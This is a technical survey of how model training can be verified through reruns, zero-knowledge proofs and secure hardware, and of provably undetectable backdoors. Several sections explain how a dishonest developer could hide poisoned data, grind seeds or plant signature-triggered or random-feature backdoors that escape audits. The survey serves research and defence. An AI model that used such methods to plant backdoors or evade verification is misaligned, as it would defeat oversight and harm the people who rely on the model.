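Choi and colleagues state that the protocol cannot detect small additions of data, and therefore cannot yet find an inserted backdoor. It also misses small edits to the weights. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments contained about 420,000 tokens. That is less than one of the 18,000 batches in this GPT-2 run, and 0.005% of that run's training data. The smallest addition Choi and colleagues tested on GPT-2, the 5% of program code, was about 24.6 million tokens, nearly 60 times as many.

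Suppose the developer replaces one listed batch with a batch of poisoned documents. The memorization test doesn't check the poisoned documents, and the omitted batch is only 0.1% of the segment, far below the 5% that the test can detect. The number of training steps is unchanged, so the weights probably don't move much further than usual. The verifier would have to happen to repeat the training for the right segment, which has a one in six chance if it repeats three of the 18. Even then, the effect of changing one batch in a thousand would have to stand out from the rounding differences.

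If the developer scatters the documents instead, every segment contains about 14 of them. Any segment the verifier checks will then include some, but they make up only about 23,000 of its 491 million tokens, so their effect is even more likely to fall within the tolerance. Nobody has tried this on the GPT-2 run, and Souly and colleagues' smallest model had nearly five times as many weights, so the number of documents needed might differ. The exact number hardly matters, though, because the documents are such a small share of each segment.

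### Poison that the developer declares

The cases so far involve a dishonest developer. If an outsider planted the 250 documents and the developer lists them truthfully, the transcript should pass every test, as it would pass Berghoff's complete check. The hashes of the poisoned documents go into the seed with the others, and the memorization test confirms that the model trained on them.

A better protocol would catch more hidden poison, but even a perfect one would always accept this honest transcript. A dishonest developer might even prefer to declare the poisoned documents, because 250 among millions attract little attention and the verifier has no false statement to expose.

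### Training that repeats exactly

If reruns matched to the last bit, the verifier would need no tolerance, and a single undisclosed document in a repeated segment would almost always give it away. This has become possible for language models of useful size. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a model with 1.61 billion weights on 400 billion tokens so that anyone can repeat any step on a single ordinary computer, including one with a different kind of chip. They had to remove every source of variation they knew of:

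- Every sum follows one fixed order on all hardware.
- A multiplication followed by an addition always rounds twice, because some chips would otherwise combine the two and round once.
- Numbers extremely close to zero become exactly zero, as they already do on Apple's graphics chips.
- Each random number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence.
- The order of the data stays the same however many machines take part.

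Training took about four weeks on 48 GPUs and ran roughly five times slower than with standard software. The model was trained on only a tenth as much text as a comparable open model, and does worse on benchmarks.

Repeating the whole run to check it would also take years on one GPU of the same type, because training took roughly 85,000 steps, each on a batch of about 4.7 million tokens. Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check a few steps each. They write that the final hash "definitively proves that the model was trained exactly as declared", but that will be true only when someone has repeated every step.

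Exact repetition takes fewer resources if the verifier has the same type of GPU and the same software as the trainer. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) uses this matching setup to check companies that fine-tune models for clients. The company hashes the full state of training at every step and seals the record before it learns which steps the auditor will repeat. In tests on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, all 2,100 repeated steps matched exactly. For a 7-billion-weight model, the method made training 13% to 50% slower, depending on the length of the texts. Designs that let verifiers use different hardware, such as *OVIG*, still have to allow for small differences between honest runs.

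Xia and colleagues also tried choosing which steps to repeat by looking for unusual losses and weight changes, as Choi and colleagues do with segments. The 15% of steps that looked most unusual included 9 of 15 steps where the trainer had secretly quadrupled the learning rate, but only 1 of 15 where the trainer had skipped the update. Compared with random choice, this method cut auditing time by at least half when the signals worked and increased it by 38% when they failed. A batch containing one poisoned document would probably look ordinary, so random choice may be safer against backdoors.

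Liu and Sharma compared their system, which repeats 1% of steps during training, with Choi and colleagues' statistical test. The system caught additions of the size used in poisoning attacks almost every time, while the test could not reliably detect added data. But Liu and Sharma spread the additions evenly over the run. Exact repetition removes the advantage of spreading poison thinly. As with Berghoff's spot-checks, though, a developer who puts all the poison in one step would usually escape detection.

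Proof of training data also detects poison only in data that the trainer did not declare. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that an audit does not remove biases that come from the declared data, and Xia and colleagues place "committed-but-harmful data poisoning" outside the scope of their system.

### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers usually train language models by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Choi and colleagues' protocol does not cover reinforcement learning, because the training data includes the model's own answers, which nobody can hash before training starts.

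The verifier can get around this problem by generating the answers again, provided the same weights, prompts and seed always produce the same answers. Until recently, language models often gave different answers to the same prompt even when set to pick the most likely word every time. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the company Thinking Machines Lab traced this in September 2025 mainly to changes in the number of requests a server handles at once, which alter the order in which it adds numbers. Its corrected software gave identical answers in 1,000 runs of a model with 8 billion weights, but reduced the server's throughput by about 61.5%. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, cut that loss to about 34%. Together with another project, slime, they also made a complete reinforcement learning run reproducible.

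Large systems use one program to generate the answers and another to do the training. Both calculate the probability of every token, but their results differ slightly. Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, found that this difference can ruin the training. In a test on a model with 30 billion weights, accuracy on a mathematics competition fell from 34.3% to 2.2%. Forcing both programs to add in the same order can reduce training speed by up to 91%, so they removed the sums whose results depend on order. Where possible, each GPU calculates complete results, so there are no partial results to add. Elsewhere, the GPUs convert their partial results to integers, which give the same total in any order. The two programs then agreed exactly, and each training step took 0.98 to 1.04 times as long as normal. *Detent* (2026) describes another way to generate repeatable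 answers at close to normal speed, and *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the training software for DeepSeek-V4, a leading Chinese model, is deterministic from end to end.

Most of this work aims to make training stable rather than to let outsiders inspect it. Zhu and colleagues showed that two programs inside one system produce matching results, but they did not show that an outsider can repeat the run from a sealed record. Their result does suggest that the overhead of exact matching need not be an obstacle.

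An auditor without any record of the training can only look for traces in the finished model. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) tests whether a developer trained on a particular prompt, given the finished model and the one it started from. Prompts that the original model already handled well leave a weak trace, because the model had little left to learn from them.

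A full record would need more than the prompts and the weights. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes a hash chain that covers every weight update and every response from the environment, meaning whatever the model acts on during training, such as a game or a computer. It warns that replaying these responses does not certify the training, because the replay leaves out the optimizer's state and the random numbers. The verifier would also need the program that scores the answers. Even then, if an attacker had changed that program to reward answers containing a backdoor, and the developer had listed it without knowing about the change, an exact rerun would give the same scores and the same backdoored model.

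## Zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware

A verifier who checks a training run by repeating it needs a lot of computing power and access to data and weights that may be private or valuable. A zero-knowledge proof could verify every step while keeping the data and weights secret. Secure hardware can also cover the whole run, with much less computation. A chip that the developer cannot easily manipulate records which code and data went in and which weights came out.

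### How a proof of training works

In federated learning, participants can prove in zero knowledge that a hidden update is small. For a whole training run, the procedure has four stages:

1. **Commitment:** The developer publishes commitments to the training data D and the starting weights W₀, and later to the finished weights W. As in federated learning, a commitment fixes the contents without revealing them.
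2. **Computation:** The developer trains the model and keeps the intermediate results. Software translates the training procedure into a long list of equations that link these numbers.
3. **Proof:** The developer uses the numbers and equations to compute a proof of the statement "W is the result of running this procedure on D, starting from W₀".
4. **Check:** The verifier tests the proof against the commitments without seeing D, W₀ or W.

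If the statement is false, nobody can feasibly produce a proof that passes.

Checking a computation can be much faster than repeating it. Suppose a developer claims that multiplying two matrices A and B gives C. The verifier can pick a random vector r and test whether A(Br) = Cr, and a wrong C will almost certainly fail. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, this test takes about 3 million multiplications, compared with a billion for multiplying A and B in the ordinary way. Proof systems use related shortcuts on matrices the verifier cannot see.

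A complete proof would expose tampering that spot-checks usually miss. If someone edited the weights by hand between two training steps, or added one undeclared batch of poisoned data, the final weights W would no longer be the result of the stated procedure.

### Current costs

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single answer from a finished model, because training is long, often random, and far more complex. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Kaizen system needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier. At that speed, proving 18,000 steps, the number in Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run, would take about six months. Liu and Sharma cite a system that proves an update in less than a second, but for a network with only 10 million weights.

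The largest model in any of these training proofs has 13 billion weights, according to Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang's *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. The system used for that proof, VeriLoRA, took about 250 seconds to prove one step of fine-tuning a small adapter, so 10,000 steps would take about 29 days unless the developer proved several at once. The paper also cites an estimate that proving the pretraining of a leading model with existing methods would multiply the cost by about 500,000. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost about $50 trillion to prove.

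Liang and colleagues avoid this computation by leaving training out of the proof. Their system proves only how well a finished model does on text that an auditor chooses, although its name stands for "proof of training". For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. A model with a backdoor from 250 poisoned documents would normally pass, because the auditor would have no reason to include the trigger in the text.

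### A proposal for frontier pretraining

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a way to bring the cost down by proving only samples of a run. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers a specification of the training procedure, the root of a hash tree of the dataset, and the root of another tree of the starting weights.
2. The auditor picks some examples at random, and the developer proves that it carried out the first training step on them correctly.
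3. At every later step, the developer hashes selected intermediate results from each layer and adds the hashes to a public chain. Devices on the network separately hash the traffic between the computers, so the developer cannot invent a record of a run that never happened.
4. The auditor picks steps and individual numbers to check. The developer reloads the weights from each chosen step, repeats the step, and proves in zero knowledge that the numbers match the published hashes and follow the specification.

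Most earlier systems convert a model's numbers to whole numbers before generating a proof, because shortcuts such as the matrix test need exact arithmetic. The proof therefore covers a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU performed. The new design writes the GPU's rounding rules into the equations.

If at least 1% of the entries in a result are wrong, checking 4,605 random entries misses all of them with a probability of at most about 10⁻²⁰. But if only one entry in a million is wrong, the same check finds it less than 0.5% of the time. The auditor also has to pick the step that was tampered with, so someone who tampers with a single step would usually escape, as with Berghoff's spot-checks.

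Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, mostly to make the calculations exactly repeatable. Nobody has built it yet, but they think a working version could be ready in about 36 months. They list thirteen unsolved problems, the riskiest of which is proving the gradient calculation for a network with at least a million weights. They say nobody has done this, presumably meaning with the GPU's own arithmetic, because they cite VeriLoRA, which proves gradient calculations with whole numbers. Their design doesn't cover reinforcement learning or models such as DeepSeek-V3, which use only some of their weights for each token.

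The developer can also commit in advance to a limit on the share of the data that a public classifier flags as unacceptable. Later proofs apply the classifier to a sample of the data. Sampling works for content that makes up a noticeable share of the dataset, but if the content is only 250 documents among millions, the sample would probably contain none of them.

### A valid proof and a false conclusion

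Even a flawless proof can mislead people about a model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026, for the USENIX Security conference) describes attacks that use the training data and leave the cryptography intact.

Their example is an insurance company that uses a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by asking a series of questions about their features, to approve or deny claims. The company saves money on every denial. An auditor wants proof that the model is accurate, and the company already knows the test examples, perhaps because they come from a public benchmark. The company can then build its training data like this:

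1. It includes every audit example with the correct label.
2. For each example and each feature, it adds two near-copies, one with the feature slightly higher and one with it slightly lower, and labels them all "deny".
3. It trains the tree in the ordinary way until every final branch contains only one label.

For 1,000 audit examples with ten features, the company adds 20,000 near-copies. The resulting tree gets every audit example right, but Luck and colleagues prove that it approves a claim only if the claim almost exactly matches one of those examples, so it denies nearly all others.

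The company can now prove in zero knowledge that standard training on the committed data produced this tree and that the tree is accurate on the audit examples. Both statements are true, so the proof is valid, but the auditor wrongly concludes that the tree will be just as accurate on new claims. That conclusion would be justified if the audit examples were a random sample chosen independently of the model, but the company built the model around them. Luck and colleagues describe the wrongdoing as "upstream of anything this baseline CMC [cryptographic model certification] protocol certifies."

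Luck and colleagues tested a harsher version of the attack on six public datasets. They gave the near-copies the wrong labels and also reversed labels in the rest of the training data. In one of these attacks, they could certify over 99% accuracy on the audit set for a model that scored under 30% on fresh samples from the same source. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question would score about 50%, so the model had learned the reversed labels well. In a fairness test, the models treated men and women almost identically on the audit data but decided almost entirely by sex on other data.

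Comparing the training data with the audit data did not expose the attack, because the attacker could add more copies of the audit examples until the two datasets' averages were close enough to pass a standard statistical test. A search for nearly identical examples with opposite labels might catch this construction, although an attacker who expected that search could look for a different one.

Luck and colleagues examined nine earlier certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of those six are vulnerable only if the auditor uses data that the developer already knows. Their proofs work as designed but do not support conclusions about new data.

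### Commit, sample, prove

The developer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the test examples, so the developer can't build the model around them. The auditor then draws n fresh examples at random from the kind of data the model will face, and the developer proves how many the model gets right.

Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most t and allows a margin δ. The model passes if its error rate on the sample is at most t + δ. The chance that a model with a true error rate above t + 2δ passes is then at most

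2e^(−2nδ²)

With n = 10,000 and δ = 2%, this is about 0.07%. If t is 5%, a model passes with up to 7% errors on the sample, and the auditor can be confident that its true error rate is at most 9%. Halving the margin to 1% requires 40,000 examples.

Each audit normally reveals its examples to the developer, so the auditor needs new ones every time. Liang and colleagues also have the developer commit first, but they let the auditor choose any text. If the auditor chose a well-known benchmark, the developer could have prepared for it before committing.

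The repaired protocol gives no assurance against backdoors. If a trigger occurs in one of every million ordinary inputs, a sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including it. Even if the sample did include it, one extra error would hardly affect the result.

Fresh test data do not fix every kind of certificate either. Some developers train with differential privacy, which adds enough noise to hide the influence of any one record. Luck and colleagues point out that a developer can copy one person's record so many times that the noise no longer hides that person's influence; a proof that the developer followed the training procedure is still valid. They suggest that each person could sign their own record and the developer could prove that every signature belongs to a different person, but they leave the details to later work.

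### One attestation, step by step

Secure hardware avoids the cost of proving each calculation. Mithril Security, the company behind PoisonGPT, worked with the Future of Life Institute on a demonstration called AICert. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, describe how it uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in most servers. An attestation works roughly like this:

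1. As the server starts, it hashes its firmware, the program that loads the operating system, and important system files. The TPM adds each hash to a register by computing new value = H(old value | new hash). Software cannot simply overwrite the register, so the final value depends on everything the server recorded.
2. The training software records hashes of the code, settings and data.
3. The server fine-tunes the model on a GPU.
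4. The software hashes the finished weights and adds that hash to the record.
5. The TPM signs the record with a key that only it can use.
6. A customer checks the signature, compares the software hashes with those of known versions, and hashes the delivered weights. If the developer shares the data, the customer can hash that too.

If someone edits the weights after step 4 or swaps the training data before step 2, the hashes in the attestation will not match the delivered weights or the declared data. Unlike an ordinary signature on a finished model, the attestation connects the weights to a particular training run.

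Aguirre and Millet acknowledge that the project does not yet detect poisoned models or datasets. If the declared data contain a backdoor, the TPM signs the data's hash like any other. Their statement earlier on the same page that a verifier could confirm that fine-tuning "did not introduce any backdoors" is therefore incorrect.

AICert was only a prototype for fine-tuning. It required publicly available data and Microsoft's Azure cloud, and no outside party had audited it. In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built a newer system on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU, which also isolate the training program from the rest of the machine. They trained GPT-2 and fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion weights. The system's measurements added less than 11% to the running time of common operations. Hashing added more time when a large dataset stayed on disk and the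 program had to hash each record as it read it. In that setup, calculating statistics for a collection of books took 577 minutes instead of 332.

### What the verifier has to trust

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the chip's signing key, which the chip maker certifies. On an NVIDIA GPU, a chain of five certificates ends in a root certificate signed with its own key, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). A verifier has to accept that root on trust. If the maker lost control of its keys, someone could sign attestations for runs that never took place. According to Millet's *AICert v1.0*, AICert also requires trust in the cloud provider because it uses a virtual TPM, a software version of the TPM chip.

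The verifier must also trust the measured software. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version of this technology, notes that attestation shows which code the machine loaded, but not whether the code is correct. A training program that secretly manipulates its random choices, as in the Dropout Attack, would still produce a genuine attestation, so the verifier would need to recognise the program's hash or examine its code.

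Finally, attestation is reliable only if nobody tampers physically with the machine. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) forged attestations using physical access and equipment that cost less than $1,000. AMD says it plans no fix because physical attacks are out of scope (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025), and Intel also places them out of scope (*TEE.fail*, 2025). This exclusion may be acceptable to a customer who rents a server from a large cloud company, but it is a serious problem when a developer trains in its own data centre, because the developer whose claims need checking also has physical access to the machines.

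Some attacks do not require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the secret behind the attestation keys of an earlier generation of AMD server processors. A verifier therefore has to know which chip signed an attestation and whether anyone has broken chips of that type.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that international agreements should not depend on chips from a few companies. Their proposal reduces that dependence, but the auditor still has to trust the network devices and the program that checks the proofs.

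### Signed records along the pipeline

Microsoft researchers Stokes, England and Kane proposed a simpler system, VAMP, in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021). The creator of each dataset, program and model publishes a manifest, a signed list of hashes and other details. Before training, the developer checks the data, labels and software against their manifests. The manifest for the finished model can then link back to all of them, and to any pretrained model it started from. A public ledger keeps the manifests in order of publication.

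Like Dahme's signed labels, the manifests prevent training from starting if someone has changed the data since its creator signed it. They do the same for the training software.

In VAMP, the developer writes the finished model's manifest, and nothing proves that the model came from the listed data. A dishonest developer could train on other data and sign a false list. AICert's hardware record is meant to prevent this. Stokes and colleagues write that a system's integrity "is assured" once the hashes match, but matching hashes show only that nothing changed after signing.

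### Where corruption can remain

A complete proof of training, or an attestation from sound hardware, extends certification back to the start of training by tying the finished weights to data, code and starting weights that the developer committed to earlier. An attacker can't edit the weights during the run or add undeclared documents without causing verification to fail. Any undetected corruption must lie in the committed inputs, in the random numbers, or in the hardware and software that the verifier trusts.

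The inputs are the easiest target for an outsider, because a complete proof, like a complete rerun, will still pass if the 250 poisoned documents are in the declared dataset. Keeping the data secret also prevents outsiders from searching it for anything suspicious. Once somebody discovers the trigger phrase, though, the developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to show whether it appears in the committed text, without revealing the rest.

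A dishonest developer could also try many random seeds and commit to the one that suits it best. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose committing to the seed before training, but this does not prevent the developer from trying many seeds first. Choi and colleagues make this harder by calculating the seed from the data, but the developer can still choose among about four billion values of a 32-bit number used in the calculation. An auditor could remove that choice by adding their own random number after the developer has committed to everything else.

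## Backdoors that inspection provably cannot find

Certifying random numbers matters because searching the finished weights may not reveal a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can plant backdoors in certain models that nobody could find in a realistic amount of time, even with all the weights and the training data. The developer only has to tamper with the random numbers.

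### What "undetectable" means

In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it. The company could then sell approvals. Testing the model's accuracy would not reveal the backdoor to the bank, because ordinary applications almost never contain such an alteration.

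The formal definition compares two training programs. The honest program returns a model. The attacker's program returns a model and a key, and the key turns any input into a similar one that gets the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every feasible test, the difference

|Pr(the test passes an honest model) − Pr(the test passes a backdoored model)|

is negligible. A test is feasible if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that sets the level of security, much as the length of a key does. A negligible difference shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n.

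No feasible test reveals more about such a backdoor than a hash check does. A scanner that passed 95% of honest models would also pass practically the same share of backdoored ones.

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if testers who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot detect it. White-box undetectability is stricter because the testers also get every weight and the training data, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains.

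### A digital signature as the trigger

Goldwasser and colleagues first show how to hide a backdoor from black-box tests in any model. In a simple version, the attacker divides the numbers in the input into n groups and chooses a secret pattern of n bits, one for each group. The network counts the non-negative numbers in each group, and the backdoor activates if every count is odd or even as the pattern specifies. An ordinary input activates it by accident with probability 2⁻ⁿ, but the attacker can make any input activate it by changing the sign of at most n numbers. However, an examiner with the weights can read the pattern and activate the backdoor too.

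A digital signature removes that flaw. The attacker treats every input as three parts: the main content w, one bit y and some space σ for a signature. If h is the original model, the backdoored one computes

h̃(w, y, σ) = the answer that y stands for, if σ is a valid signature on (w, y); otherwise h(w, y, σ)

The model contains only the public key. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which h̃ and h differ. Seeing other people's triggered inputs doesn't help, because a signature on one message is useless for another.

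The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse (one-way functions). Secure digital signatures depend on the same assumption, so if it were false, nobody could sign models securely either.

This backdoor also undermines tests of robustness. Suppose a training method produced models that no small change to an input could fool. A developer could add the signature check to such a model, and the key's owner could then fool it on every input. A customer who could only send inputs and read outputs could not tell the backdoored model from the original.

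An examiner who has the weights may notice the components added to check signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the signature check can fit into about four layers, so it would not make a large network deeper, but they do not prove that an examiner would miss it.

Fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor. On ordinary inputs the signature check always fails, so the gradients of its weights are usually zero, as they are in the backdoors that Hong and colleagues built by hand. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a more general result, using three copies of a network that decide by majority vote. Changing any single weight can affect only one vote, which isn't enough to change the majority, so every gradient is zero and fine-tuning changes nothing. A buyer who tried to fine-tune this network would soon notice that its weights weren't changing, so the method suits an attacker whose customers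 use the model without fine-tuning it.

### A backdoor made of random numbers

The white-box construction uses random Fourier features, a method from 2007. The network has one hidden layer. Its weights are random and stay fixed, and only the output weights wᵢ are trained:

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

Here gᵢ is a list of random numbers from the normal distribution (the bell curve), bᵢ is a single random number, and ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ means multiplying gᵢ and x entry by entry and adding the results.

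The attacker picks a secret list k as the key and then draws each gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is almost exactly a half-integer, such as 0.5 or 2.5. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds k to the input. Suppose ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ is 0.1 and ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is 2.5. The cosine changes from cos(2π × 0.1) = 0.81 to cos(2π × 2.6) = −0.81. The same happens to every other cosine, so the sum changes sign and the model gives the opposite answer. The key can be zero in most places, so the attacker needs to alter only a small part of the input.

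The lists gᵢ look like ordinary normal random numbers to someone who doesn't know k, but along the direction of k they lie in thin, evenly spaced layers, which researchers call "Gaussian pancakes". Finding those layers is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The proof assumes that even quantum computers cannot solve these problems efficiently, and newer encryption standards rely on the same kind of assumption.

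The proof works by contradiction. Suppose an examiner could quickly tell backdoored networks from honestly trained ones. Anyone with a set of lists of unknown origin could then train a network on top of them and use the examiner's verdict to learn whether the lists contained pancakes. Training is also fast, so this would be a fast way to solve a problem assumed to be hard.

Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, common units that output zero for negative inputs. It relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a few quantities that vary together among many that do not.

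The random-features backdoor has two weaknesses. First, the same key k works on every input, so a defender who obtained one application before and after the alteration could subtract one version from the other to get k. Checking the half-integers would then prove that the backdoor was there, and a timestamp on the weights would show a date by which it had been inserted. Second, although the backdoor is still undetectable, the key gives its owner little advantage over an ordinary attacker. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports, crediting Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, that anyone can efficiently find even stronger ways to fool these models without the key.

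### Which models the proofs cover

Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box proofs, which assume an examiner who has the weights, cover only networks with a single hidden layer of fixed random weights. Their conclusion that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is therefore too broad for the white-box case.

Bogdanov and colleagues extend white-box undetectability to deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input into fewer numbers, the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, such as pixel values. The key is a list z of +1s and −1s, and the attacker chooses the first layer so that it maps z almost to zero. Adding z to an input then barely changes the output, so the attacker can create two different inputs that produce nearly the same output.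 This is a weaker power than choosing the output.

Even an examiner with unlimited computing power could tell these models from honest ones with an advantage of only about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This is small when the first layer compresses a lot. In the researchers' demonstration on pictures of clothing, however, m was 256 and n was 784, so √(m/n) was about 0.57, and the theorem gives the attacker little assurance at that size.

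In a separate experiment with 100 inputs and 10 outputs, the secret list produced an output of size 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the smallest that any of three other search methods achieved was 0.03. The theorem doesn't cover a backdoor this strong, because an examiner with unlimited computing power could detect it. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no feasible test could detect it.

| Backdoor | Hidden from | Models | Assumption |
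|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Testers who only send inputs | Any | One-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier features | Examiners with weights and training data | One hidden layer of cosines with fixed random weights | Lattice problems are hard |
| Random ReLUs | Examiners with weights and training data | One hidden layer of ReLUs with fixed random weights | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Compressing first layer | Examiners with weights, up to a small advantage | Deep networks that meet the three conditions | None for hiding it; lattice problems for keeping others from using it |

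None of these white-box proofs applies to an ordinary language model, in which training changes all the layers. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in the random starting weights could survive such training. Other researchers have proposed undetectable backdoors for arbitrary networks, including language models, using obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can work out what is inside. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) calls obfuscation impractical and offers a method based on sparse PCA for image classifiers with many layers. Bogdanov and colleagues add that in the obfuscation scheme even honest models must contain scrambled programs, which normal training does not produce.

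*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes another backdoor design for language models, which builds cryptographic functions directly into the weights. Nobody without the key can trigger the backdoor, even with full access to the weights. However, it is not fully undetectable, so an examiner might see that a model has a backdoor without being able to find out what it does.

### Certifying the random numbers

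In the random-features construction, the developer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data, so a signed record of the data and code would be correct. Berghoff's hash tree also includes the starting weights, but the developer can list the planted numbers there, and a complete rerun will reproduce the delivered model exactly. A zero-knowledge proof of training from those starting weights to the finished ones would also be valid. Publishing the random numbers doesn't help, since they look like any others.

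Taking the choice of numbers away from the developer helps. If a public generator has to produce them from a short seed, such as the seed that Choi and colleagues calculate from the dataset, the developer can only try one seed after another. Suppose that a value within 0.05 of a half-integer is close enough. A random list then has a one in ten chance of fitting a key chosen in advance, and the chance that all 100 lists in a small network fit is one in 10¹⁰⁰, so trying four billion seeds would make no practical difference.

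The random number generator also has to be sound. Dual EC DRBG, a generator in an official US standard, turned out to have a backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three solutions:

- The customer supplies the random numbers along with the data.
- The developer proves that it drew the numbers correctly.
- Several servers generate the numbers together, and at least one of them is honest.

For the last of these, each server could pick a number and publish its hash, and then all could reveal their numbers and add them up. No server can change its number after seeing the others, so one honest server is enough to make the total unpredictable.

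All three work only if the customer already knows which algorithm the developer should run. That is realistic when the developer only rents out computing power, but many customers also pay for expertise and let the developer choose the architecture and the training method. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this case much harder. Certified random numbers would not stop such a developer from adding a signature check to the model.

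### Cleaning a model without finding the backdoor

A user can also try to make a backdoor harmless without knowing whether there is one. Goldwasser and colleagues propose adding random noise to the input several times and averaging the model's answers. If the noise has size σ and the answers lie between −1 and 1, the averaged model h̄ satisfies

|h̄(x) − h̄(x′)| ≤ (3.84/σ) × distance between x and x′

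To move the answer from −1 to 1, an attacker has to change the input by at least about half of σ. More noise gives more protection but makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows σ can design a backdoor that uses larger changes.

Averaging a model's answers over similar inputs can also fail, as Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. An attacker who wants to control the answer for one particular person can corrupt the model's answers on everything similar to that person's data, which makes the average wrong too. The paper's method instead queries the model on inputs that are far away. The paper compares this to handwashing, because the method is meant to remove a backdoor's effect without first detecting the backdoor.

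The idea comes from 1980s methods for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program P adds two numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To calculate x + y, the user picks a random number u, uses P to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses P to add the two results. Each of the three answers has a 15% chance of being wrong, so the final one is wrong at most 45% of the time. Repeating this with many values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

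A model's backdoor is not random, so the user has to choose the questions more carefully. Each question on its own must look like an ordinary random input, on which the model is usually right, but the answers together must determine the correct answer for the input the attacker chose. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show how to do this when the correct answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial of the inputs. For another class of functions, which includes shallow decision trees, they can rebuild the entire model free of the backdoor's influence.

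The method for linear functions needs no training examples, and the number of queries to the model doesn't grow with the number of input variables. But the original model has to be very accurate. To guarantee a final error of at most δ with d input variables, the basic version requires the model to be within δ/(20d) of a linear function on nearly all inputs. With 1,000 variables, that is 20,000 times smaller than δ.

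The assumption about the correct answers matters more. A user can measure a model's accuracy on fresh examples but often has to assume that the true relationship is nearly linear. Nobody has shown that recognising photographs or writing text has a structure that would make this approach work. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that it could be useful in practice.

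### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

A defender may not need to clean the model if they can recognise a triggered input when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest function f and the kind of inputs it will receive.
2. Chance picks one of those inputs, x*, as the trigger.
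3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that gives a different answer on x* but disagrees with f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

The defender can examine the function completely. The trigger must be random because an attacker who could choose it could also swap the roles of the original function f and the backdoored function f*, and no one could then tell which one was backdoored.

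With unlimited computing power, the defender wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/V. Here V is the VC dimension, which measures the flexibility of a class of functions by the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The defender uses the suspect function to label about 1/(5ε) random inputs, then learns a new function from these labels. Roughly four times out of five, the sample contains none of the altered inputs. The defender repeats this with new samples and compares the learned functions' majority answer on the input in question with the suspect function's answer. If the two differ, the input is probably the trigger.

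With realistic computing power, detection still works for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently. It fails for the class of all reasonably small programs if one-way functions and secure obfuscation exist. The attacker can then scramble a program so that nobody can tell whether its answer has been changed on a particular input, even when given that input.

Defending is sometimes much easier than learning. In a decision tree of yes-or-no questions, a random input reaches a given answer k questions deep with probability 2⁻ᵏ. A backdoor that affects very few inputs is therefore usually deep in the tree, so the defender can count the questions and reject any input that needs too many.

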